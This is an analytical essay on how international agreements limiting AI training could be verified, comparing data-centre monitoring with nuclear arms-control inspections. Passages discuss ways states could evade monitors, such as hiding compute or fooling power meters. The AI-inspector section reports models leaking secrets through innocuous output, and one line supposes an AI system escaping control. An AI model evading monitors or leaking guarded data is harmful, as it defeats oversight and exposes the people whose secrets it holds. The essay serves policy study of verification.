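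The most direct solution would be to train large models in dedicated buildings and keep military work out of them. This would help with the declared run, but the monitor would still be interested in the military buildings because the host could carry out an undeclared run there. The host would also have to show that those buildings could not support one.

Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this by limiting connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside links could carry a model's answers, but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would need to see the hardware and monitor the connections, but they would not need the code. The armed forces could use a model on these machines without showing inspectors what they used it for. If they wanted to train a large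 model of their own, they would have to do it elsewhere and declare it.

Separating military chips from commercial ones would cost money because shared chips spend less time idle. Suppose the armed forces needed 100,000 chips for three months a year. They could borrow them from commercial users on a shared site, but would have to buy their own for a separate one. At \$40,000 per chip, including its share of the building, that would cost \$4 billion, and the equipment would be unused for nine months a year. A government that valued the agreement highly could accept this cost, and it might want a reserve for emergencies anyway.

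The size of a separate military site would also indicate how much compute the armed forces had, and an enemy would know which building to attack. Iran faced a similar danger when the 2015 agreement concentrated its centrifuges at a plant that was easier to bomb. A state that feared sabotage might prefer to hide military work among commercial work, even though inspections would then be harder to accept.

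### What outsiders can already see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, which could be enough to identify special cooling equipment and deliveries of machines. Infrared sensors could detect heat from the chips. A site's electricity use also roughly indicates how much computing it does, although a government might need spies to get another country's grid data.

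Estimating a site's chip count from its electricity use leaves a wide margin of error. If a site draws 560 megawatts, and each chip and its share of the cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, the site has 400,000 chips. But if the power needed per chip could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2 kilowatts, the site could have between 280,000 and about 467,000 chips. A monitor would need to count the chips to narrow that range. The count would therefore reveal something new about a site that outsiders have already found, but much less than it would about a hidden site.

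Power and heat are much weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. A site training a model and one answering customers' questions may use similar amounts of electricity. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". Existing openness is therefore greatest for the chip inventory, in the first row of the table, and least for the workload records, in the last. This is a problem for Daley's agreement, because those are the records that would distinguish a declared run from other work.

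Wasil and colleagues mention that a state could hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water or placing it inside a power station, where heavy equipment and heat would attract less attention. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than search for secret buildings. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so a monitor could follow the chips from the factory. The monitor would also learn a lot about a country's industry from the resulting inventory, including its dependence on foreign suppliers.

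Satellites cover the United States and China equally well, but other sources probably do not. American companies tell investors what they spend on data centres, and applications for building permits and power connections can show where a site is and how large it will be. Comparable local records are likely to be harder for foreigners to obtain in China. If so, China would learn less from inspections than the United States would about subjects that American sources already make public. The CIA expected the same of the Soviet Union in 1951.

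The United States has a different source of information on China through its control over chip exports. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He said he had seen few orders for it because China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The American government learns from licences about the chips it allows out. As China makes more of its own chips, licences will cover a smaller share of its compute, and an inspector's count of Chinese chips will reveal more.

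The same report mentions new American restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent compute. A Chinese laboratory could in principle train a model in a third country, where satellite images and inspections of China would not find it. Daley accepts that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services.

### Why published models reveal little

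Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. A country whose companies do this still has important secrets to protect, because the weights reveal little about how much compute the country has or what its armed forces do with it, the two things a rival most wants to know.

Training a standard model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in its training data. Anyone can count the weights in a published model, but the file does not record the number of tokens. A model with 2 trillion weights takes $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train on 50 trillion tokens and $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ on 100 trillion. Under the threshold in the earlier example, the developer would have to declare the second run but not the first, even though the two files would be the same size. The longer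 run would probably produce a better model, so testing the model could hint at how long the run was, but a better training method could have the same effect.

The weights also do not show the failed experiments, the unpublished models or the compute used to serve customers. An army could download the same model, train it further on secret data and never release the result. Baker and colleagues argue that checks on public AI products would similarly miss non-public uses such as cyber attacks or disinformation, and that a dishonest company might recognise the test and change its product's answers. Testing a downloaded copy prevents the company from changing answers during the test, but covers only that copy.

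Inspecting a training run is safer if the laboratory has already released the resulting model, because a monitor will learn nothing new from the model's structure or size. But the training data and methods may still be secret, and so may everything else on the cluster.

### How better analysis could make states share less

A state could still lose some security even if every record looked harmless by itself. Daley argues that a rival could combine the records with other information, and that AI makes this easier. Regular reports of total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Patterns of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's compute is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific publications and shipping data, even a very narrow report could help a rival work out when the next model will be ready. The rival could also store the reports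 and analyse them years later with better tools.

Daley thinks this could start a feedback loop:

1. The host fears what a rival could infer from its records, so it shares fewer of them.
2. The monitor becomes less certain that the host is complying.
3. Better analysis restores some of that certainty, but it also makes it harder for the host to know what its records give away.
4. The host assumes the worst and becomes more cautious, while the monitor asks for more access.

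Politicians who oppose an agreement could speed up the loop by pointing to the remaining uncertainty and demanding a higher standard of proof, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did in the 1960s. The higher standard would require more intrusive monitoring, which would increase the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor could make an agreement harder to reach.

Better analysis affects both components of the trade-off's severity. It lowers severity by reducing the number of records a monitor needs for a given chance of detection, but raises it by increasing what a rival can learn from each record. If better analysis halved the records needed and tripled the harm from each, severity would rise by half. If the harm from each record rose by only half instead, severity would fall by a quarter. Daley shows that the first outcome is possible but gives no measurements to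 show that it is more likely than the second.

Some of the harm would occur even without an agreement, because a rival can already apply AI to satellite images and job advertisements. The agreement adds only the harm from extra inferences that the compliance records make possible. That harm could still be large, because one reliable figure from inside a data centre might resolve uncertainties that many outside clues had not.

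Delaying the reports would reduce the harm, because a laboratory's schedule for this month is worth much more to a competitor now than it will be in three years. But Daley's agreement is supposed to give warning, and it fails if the monitor discovers a run only after the country has trained and copied the model. The whole run in the earlier example took 29 days, so a monthly report could arrive too late. The monitor would need frequent reports, which are the kind that reveal a laboratory's schedule.

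Daley's main remedy is to extend demonstrable control from single tools to the whole agreement. Each channel would separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the host could also check what the monitor kept and passed on. Daley calls this "filterability" and considers it unproven against a hostile state. Daley also wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to test the methods together before serious negotiations begin. Seismologists spent two decades on similar work for the test ban, and states later used it in the treaty's verification system. Daley does not think AI policy can wait that long.

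### The case that AI is no harder to inspect than nuclear weapons

Baker (2023) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problems in checking large training runs would shrink to a level that states have already managed in nuclear arms control. Nearly every state has told inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Disclosing the address of a data centre seems modest by comparison. States have also allowed inspectors and their equipment close to objects as sensitive as nuclear missiles.

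Baker also thinks states could begin with a limited system and expand it. International nuclear inspections started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they agreed to inspections of long-range ones. In each branch of nuclear arms control, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems did have major failures, and Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon while being inspected under one of them.

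The comparison is convincing about locations, since outsiders can find most large data centres anyway, but less so about workloads. An inspector who learned where a missile silo was did not learn how the missile worked, whereas a record of a training run could reveal the method that produced the model. Baker knows this, so the argument depends on developing ways to check chips without exposing the work on them. Daley doubts that anyone can build such methods and make them secure against a hostile state. Their positions are closer than they seem, since Baker describes what would follow if this research succeeded and Daley describes what might happen if it did not.

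Baker also uses the nuclear record in a way that favours Baker's own conclusion, counting a problem as manageable if some nuclear agreement succeeded despite an equal or greater one. Such cases are good evidence that states can sometimes accept these risks, but they don't show how often states refused them, as the Soviet Union did with inspections for most of the Cold War. Baker also acknowledges that AI security was a fairly low priority for states in 2023 and that they would probably accept less burden from checks than they did for nuclear weapons.

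The later report by Baker and colleagues gives another reason to expect less exposure. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and costs billions of dollars, so an agreement could exempt smaller computers, and monitors could ignore places without many AI chips. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the necessary technologies are unbuilt or have not been seriously tested. They also warn that unrestrained monitoring could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

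Fujimoto and Benz see no AI equivalent of the neutron readings that distinguished the SS-20 missile from the SS-25. No measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm, and experts disagree on how to interpret a model's inner workings. Daley's agreement avoids this problem because its monitor would only count operations.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI several times without announcing any monitoring of compute. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 this was still the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva talks did not continue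 after the American administration changed.

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that, before the talks began, the analyst Paul Triolo expected them to settle only basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier AI model. Even that would help an agreement like Daley's, which has to define what countries must declare.

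During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both measures but does not include inspections, chip counts or declarations of training runs. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange ideas about testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

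These measures carry little security risk because each government decides what to tell the other. For the same reason, they cannot show whether a government has left something out. For example, the United States could use an incident channel to warn China that an American AI system had escaped control, but it could also choose not to.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because a data centre's records could show that a military model had run, but not whether an officer had considered its advice before giving an order. To check that, an inspector would have to see how the armed forces make decisions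 in a crisis, which is probably more dangerous to reveal than anything on Daley's list.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi also differed on international rules. Xi's call for cooperation does not show that China would accept inspectors, just as some American offers of inspection during the Cold War did not show that the United States would. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

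## Tests of instruments and procedures that limit what inspectors learn

American inspectors could use an X-ray machine to check a secret missile at Votkinsk because the Soviet hosts could confirm what the machine had recorded. Few monitoring tools give hosts control they can verify in this way. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman compares a human inspector with a fixed camera. The host can decide where an inspector goes and for how long, and can confiscate the inspector's notes, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. The two sides can agree in advance where a camera points and how much detail it records.

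The host also has to believe that these limits hold. It knows what human eyes can see, but it may suspect that a new sensor collects more than the monitoring state admits. The monitoring state could explain exactly how the sensor works, but that might reveal technology its own armed forces use. A state may therefore be unable to use its best sensors under a treaty, so Vaynman sees an advantage in familiar and even outdated equipment.

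A perfect instrument would make co-location harmless, because it would collect nothing at the site except proof of compliance. Researchers have come closest to this when checking single objects, and have made less progress on sites where inspectors also have to rule out hidden activity.

### A forecast for four technologies

In 2021 Vaynman assessed how four technologies might affect future agreements. The table summarises that forecast, which is based on reasoning about each technology, not on trials.

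| Technology | Unilateral monitoring | Demonstrable control | Hiding violations | Effect on agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better | Mostly irrelevant, since they stay outside the country | Harder, although a cheat can design decoys for known sensors | More likely |
| Drones | Better, but with limits and risks | Worse | Similar to satellites | More likely if states use drones unilaterally, less likely if inspections depend on them |
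| 3D printing | Worse if states can rebuild scrapped weapons, better if spies can reach networked printers | Better | Easier | Mixed |
| AI | Faster analysis, but with unexpected failures | Much worse | Easier, for example with faked images | Less likely |

A drone can leave its agreed route to photograph something else. To prove that it won't, the monitoring state might have to reveal the drone's flight-control software. A factory that uses 3D printers could show inspectors the digital files it prints from and the printers' sensor records instead of the whole production line, but a list of replacement parts might still reveal which weapons were wearing out.

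The forecast was most pessimistic about AI, partly because of the hidden inferences that also worry Daley. Much of the discussion was about how small changes to a picture could fool image classifiers. AI has since become far better at finding weaknesses in computer systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such models make it harder to trust any monitoring device that runs complicated software, although they could also help its designers find the flaws first.

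### A yes-or-no answer from a 1980s computer

Nuclear warheads give off radiation that can confirm they are real, but a full measurement would also reveal their design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it to pass a fake. These needs conflict because an inspector who could examine the device freely after a measurement might find secret data in it.

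Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed about thirty years of attempts to build a device that satisfies a host with classified items to protect and also gives an inspector high confidence in the result. No device had done both, which they blame on a lack of trust in the electronics. An American system for a joint project with Russia and the IAEA needed five computers. Britain and Norway, which began working together in 2007, built two prototypes. One detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for warhead material, and the other measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes.

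They built their own device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit. Its makers are also very unlikely to have planted a weakness to exploit in a warhead detector that nobody had yet designed.

The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count in each group, $M_i$, with the count from a trusted reference warhead, $T_i$:

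$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

A high total means the two items differ. A group with 20,600 gamma rays instead of 20,000 adds 18 to the total, whereas chance would typically add about 2 if the reference measurement was equally long. The two governments would have to agree on the total above which an item fails, allowing for differences in age and manufacture between genuine warheads.

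In 450 measurements, Kütt and Glaser found that the device could detect subtle differences between radiation sources. They used weak laboratory sources of sodium-22 and caesium-137, not warheads. The old processor solves only part of the trust problem, because the computer needs two new circuit cards to power the detector and digitise its signals, and a state could try to hide a modern chip in an old casing. The device must also store the reference measurement, which is secret.

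### Comparing two objects without measuring either

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested a physical version that never records the secret, so no device has to protect it afterwards. A beam of neutrons passes through an object and makes bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the bubble counts would normally form a rough picture of the object's inside. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors with the opposite picture.

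Suppose that the beam makes 1,200 bubbles in a detector when nothing is in the way. An inspection would work like this:

1. The host privately measures a genuine warhead and finds 400 bubbles behind a thick part and 900 behind a thin part.
2. The host puts 800 bubbles in the detector for the thick part and 300 in the detector for the thin part. It prepares a matching set for every item to be inspected, including a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine.
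3. The inspector chooses the angle and the beam energy, and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item.
4. Both sides measure the strength of the beam while the items are exposed to it.
5. They count the bubbles. If an item matches the reference, every detector has about 1,200.

The inspector could have predicted a flat row of 1,200s, so the inspector learns only that the item matches. The random variation adds no information, because each count varies by about $\sqrt{1200} \approx 35$ regardless of how many bubbles came from the host and how many from the beam. A fake with its thick and thin parts reversed would produce counts of 1,700 and 700. Those counts would expose the fraud and might also reveal something about the real design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

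The random choice in step 3 stops the host from pairing a fake warhead with detectors made to match it. With $n$ items, one of them fake, the chance that the fake gets its own detectors is $1/n$. If the test misses a mismatch with probability $\beta$, the host escapes detection with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\beta .$$

For 10 items and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 19 per cent. Three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7 per cent but produce more false alarms. If a genuine item fails 1 per cent of the time, three rounds with 10 genuine items have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

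Philippe and colleagues used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood in place of warheads. They tested one matching arrangement and four fakes, adding together the counts from ten exposures of each. The matching arrangement gave a flat pattern. The test clearly caught three of the fakes, made by reversing the cubes, adding a steel cube or removing one. The evidence against the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was weaker. A genuine item would look that different about 1.3 per cent of the time. If the two sides had agreed to fail an item only when that figure was 1 per cent or lower, this fake would have passed.

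The experiment used one angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* divides fakes into those with the wrong material and those with the wrong structure. A single view could miss some of either kind, because a thick piece of one metal can block as many neutrons as a thin piece of a denser one.

Repeated inspections could also reveal information that a single inspection would not. In the experiment, a shortcut in preparing the detectors caused errors of less than 2 per cent. If a shortcut always added 10 bubbles behind the thick part of a warhead, inspectors would not notice in one inspection, where the count varies by 35 anyway. But the average of 100 inspections varies by only 3.5, so they could detect the error and learn where the thick part was. The host can prevent this by preparing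 the detectors more precisely, but it needs to know in advance how many inspections there will be.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment with a related method of hiding a warhead's properties, in which neutrons pass through both the object and a filter whose contents only the host knows. The inspector can learn the combined mass and isotopes of the two, which sets an upper limit on what the object contains. According to the paper, a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium makes this limit too loose to be useful. The method therefore still reveals some information, but the host can decide how much uncertainty to add.

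Tests of these methods are good evidence that an instrument can confirm that an object matches a genuine warhead without revealing the warhead's design. The methods work best when the inspector already has the right object and a genuine warhead to compare it with. They cannot show whether the host has more warheads in another building.

### Why covers can hide violations too

Managed access is meant for searches of whole buildings, where hosts use covers, escorts and agreed routes to protect secrets. States can practise these procedures in advance. Vaynman notes that the organisation preparing to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty practises inspection scenarios with its member states, which already understand its tools well. Exercises can show whether the rules work and where inspectors and hosts disagree. They are a weaker test of whether the procedures protect secrets, because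 a host is unlikely to risk a real secret in an exercise.

Better ways to hide unrelated secrets would make inspections safer, but Vaynman expects most of them to help hide violations too. A cover can hide a secret without hiding a violation only if inspectors can still detect some feature of the violation, such as its size, heat or radiation. The tarpaulins at the San Diego plant worked because a missile launcher was too large to miss in a brief glance.

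The size of the violation also matters when inspectors can check only a sample. Suppose a host may close 10 rooms, and inspectors may look briefly into any three of them. They have a 30 per cent chance of finding a violation that takes up one room and a 92 per cent chance of finding one that takes up five. An honest host reveals three rooms either way. Managed access therefore reduces the security lost through co-location most when the violation is large and the secrets are small. If a violation fits in one room, inspectors must see all 10 to be sure of finding it, and closing the rooms no longer protects anything.

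### Six ways to check AI computing

AI computing presents a similar problem, because the same encryption that protects a laboratory's code could hide a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large clusters of AI chips. They based the proposal on existing research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
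|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of the work they do | The monitor has to trust the chips' suppliers, and operators may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and a secure system compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Measurements show how much computing took place, and a secure cluster repeats part of the declared work | Both sides need to trust the cluster that repeats the work |
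| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations privately | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal hidden work | Other countries may not be able to confirm the findings |

The technical methods protect secrets by analysing data in a closed system that reports only an agreed result. For example, a monitor might learn that a training run used less compute than permitted, without seeing the model or its training data. Baker and colleagues think each method could verify an agreement by itself if states fully developed it, but that a determined state could probably get around today's technical methods.

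Under some proposals, states would use several methods together in case one fails. This improves detection but creates more ways for secrets to leak. Suppose three independent systems each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and a 5 per cent chance of leaking an important secret. Together they would have about an 88 per cent chance of catching the violation, but the chance of a leak would rise to about 14 per cent.

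Harack (2026) is optimistic in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Few measurements exist yet of how much information such tools reveal. Daley points to a recent study that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but does not think it shows how a whole agreement would hold up against a hostile state. Daley wants tests in which the monitor asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other data.

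### Designs and prototypes from 2026

One detailed design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes that the two sides are hostile governments with the best hackers in the world, each working with all of its country's companies. The system would work in four steps:

1. Taps on the data centre's cables copy the traffic and calculate a hash of it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
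2. The monitor receives the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
3. The monitor later picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to put the matching data into a sealed computer system at the site.
4. That system checks the data, for example by running the work again, and releases only the agreed result.

The host cannot change its account later, because altered data would no longer match the hash. A few random checks can then deter a large violation. Suppose the monitor checks one task in 10,000. If the host has given false descriptions of 30,000 tasks, the monitor has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls below 10 per cent if only 1,000 descriptions are false. The system would therefore be much better at finding a mass deployment of a banned model than at finding a few forbidden uses of a permitted one.

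In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four colleagues propose a design in which neither government has to trust a chip that the other made. Passive parts with no processor would split the light in the fibre-optic cables, and a separate gateway would remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in the labels attached to network data. The researchers estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

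Researchers have not yet built taps that can keep up with the traffic in a large AI cluster. A recent plan for verifying large training runs lists this as an unsolved problem, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a November survey.

A host could store data for a secret task on a machine and use it later, so a monitor might ask the host to erase everything on it. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo, reports first experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips and estimates how long a wipe would take on newer equipment. A full wipe of a GB200 system would take about 24 hours because its disks are slow, or about 43 minutes without the disks. Weekly full wipes would take up 14 per cent of the operator's computing time. Leaving out the disks would reduce that to 0.4 per cent, but the host could then hide data on them.

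Repeating an AI computation to check it is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same question. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes this problem when checking a model's answers. Participants regarded proving how much compute went into training as a task for future research, although Daley's proposed agreement would depend on such proof.

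Cryptographic proofs could replace the repeated work, but producing them has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation, in which the monitor checks only a sample. The host commits to a record of the whole computation, and the monitor asks to see selected entries from that record and from the model's weights. One check reveals very little, but if each check showed the monitor a random 0.1 per cent of a secret model's weights, the monitor would have seen about 63 per cent of them after 1,000 checks. Two hostile states would have to limit the number of checks or carry them out inside a sealed system.

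Power meters reveal much less about the work, which makes them easier for a host to accept. They are also easier to mislead, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy a chip uses depends on the number format, the data and how far the data travels. A monitor could narrow the uncertainty by repeating the declared work on its own machines and measuring the energy used, but the paper says no monitor can do this today. Even then, a host could choose hidden work that uses as little energy as possible.

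### Using an AI system as the inspector

Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed using AI to analyse confidential data and share only summary results. Human inspectors remember what they see, but a host could keep an AI inspector on an isolated machine and wipe the machine after the AI had given its answer. The main remaining risk would be what the answer reveals.

Recent experiments suggest that this risk is serious if the model writes freely. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret word and asked them for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but their plots and word choices often gave it away. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while models with 12 billion or more leaked heavily. A more capable AI inspector might therefore leak more.

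A determined questioner can extract secrets from a language model even when the model correctly refuses to reveal them. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found traces of such secrets in models' harmless answers. The researchers trained an AI system to exploit these traces, and it recovered full US Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

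Restricting the inspector to "pass" or "fail" would remove most of these clues, but a series of answers could still reveal a secret. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that question each other, shows that accurate exchanges can gradually disclose a secret, and that even breaking off an exchange can reveal something. If a monitor could ask whether a training run was larger than any number it chose, it could halve the range of possible sizes with each question, narrowing it to about a thousandth of the original after ten. To prevent this, the two governments would have to fix the question in advance, but the monitor could not then follow up on something suspicious.

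### What laboratory results show about a hostile state

A successful laboratory test shows that a method can work when everyone follows the procedure or cheats in the ways the researchers tried. But a government could build a copy of the system, practise against it in secret, and use an attack only once it worked reliably. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer of protection at once, every time. This argument is reasonable for a state that wants to hide its cheating, since one failure could expose it. It is less convincing for the theft of secrets, because a single successful leak can do lasting damage.

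Cheats could also pass off a failed check as an accident. A mismatched hash might come from a violation, a software bug or a cosmic ray. If a monitor checked 500 tasks a day and one honest task in 1,000 failed by accident, it would have about 180 false alarms a year. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigations, the last of which would establish the cause. Each false alarm would then expose a little more of an honest host's work, so a higher error rate would reduce the host's security as well as make cheating harder to detect.

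Even a perfect instrument cannot control what a government does with the result. A warhead test that hides the design still confirms that a particular container at a particular base holds a real warhead, which an attacker would want to know. Similarly, Daley expects rivals to combine AI records with other intelligence.

Joint development would reduce some of these risks. Vaynman doubts that the United States could convince a rival that an American AI tool had strict limits, but thinks the two countries might trust one they had built together from the beginning. They could use technology that neither side needed to keep secret, and each could try to defeat the design before relying on it. But both would also learn how the system fails, which would help either one cheat later.

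The instruments also work only at sites that the monitor knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a version of the network-tap proposal published by Oxford University, does not cover hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites one study that found that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could be detected. The paper notes that this does not establish the smallest facility that outsiders could find, and that researchers have paid too little attention to states that actively hide their chips. If a monitor has to search other buildings for a hidden data centre, the host faces the problem of co-location again in each one.
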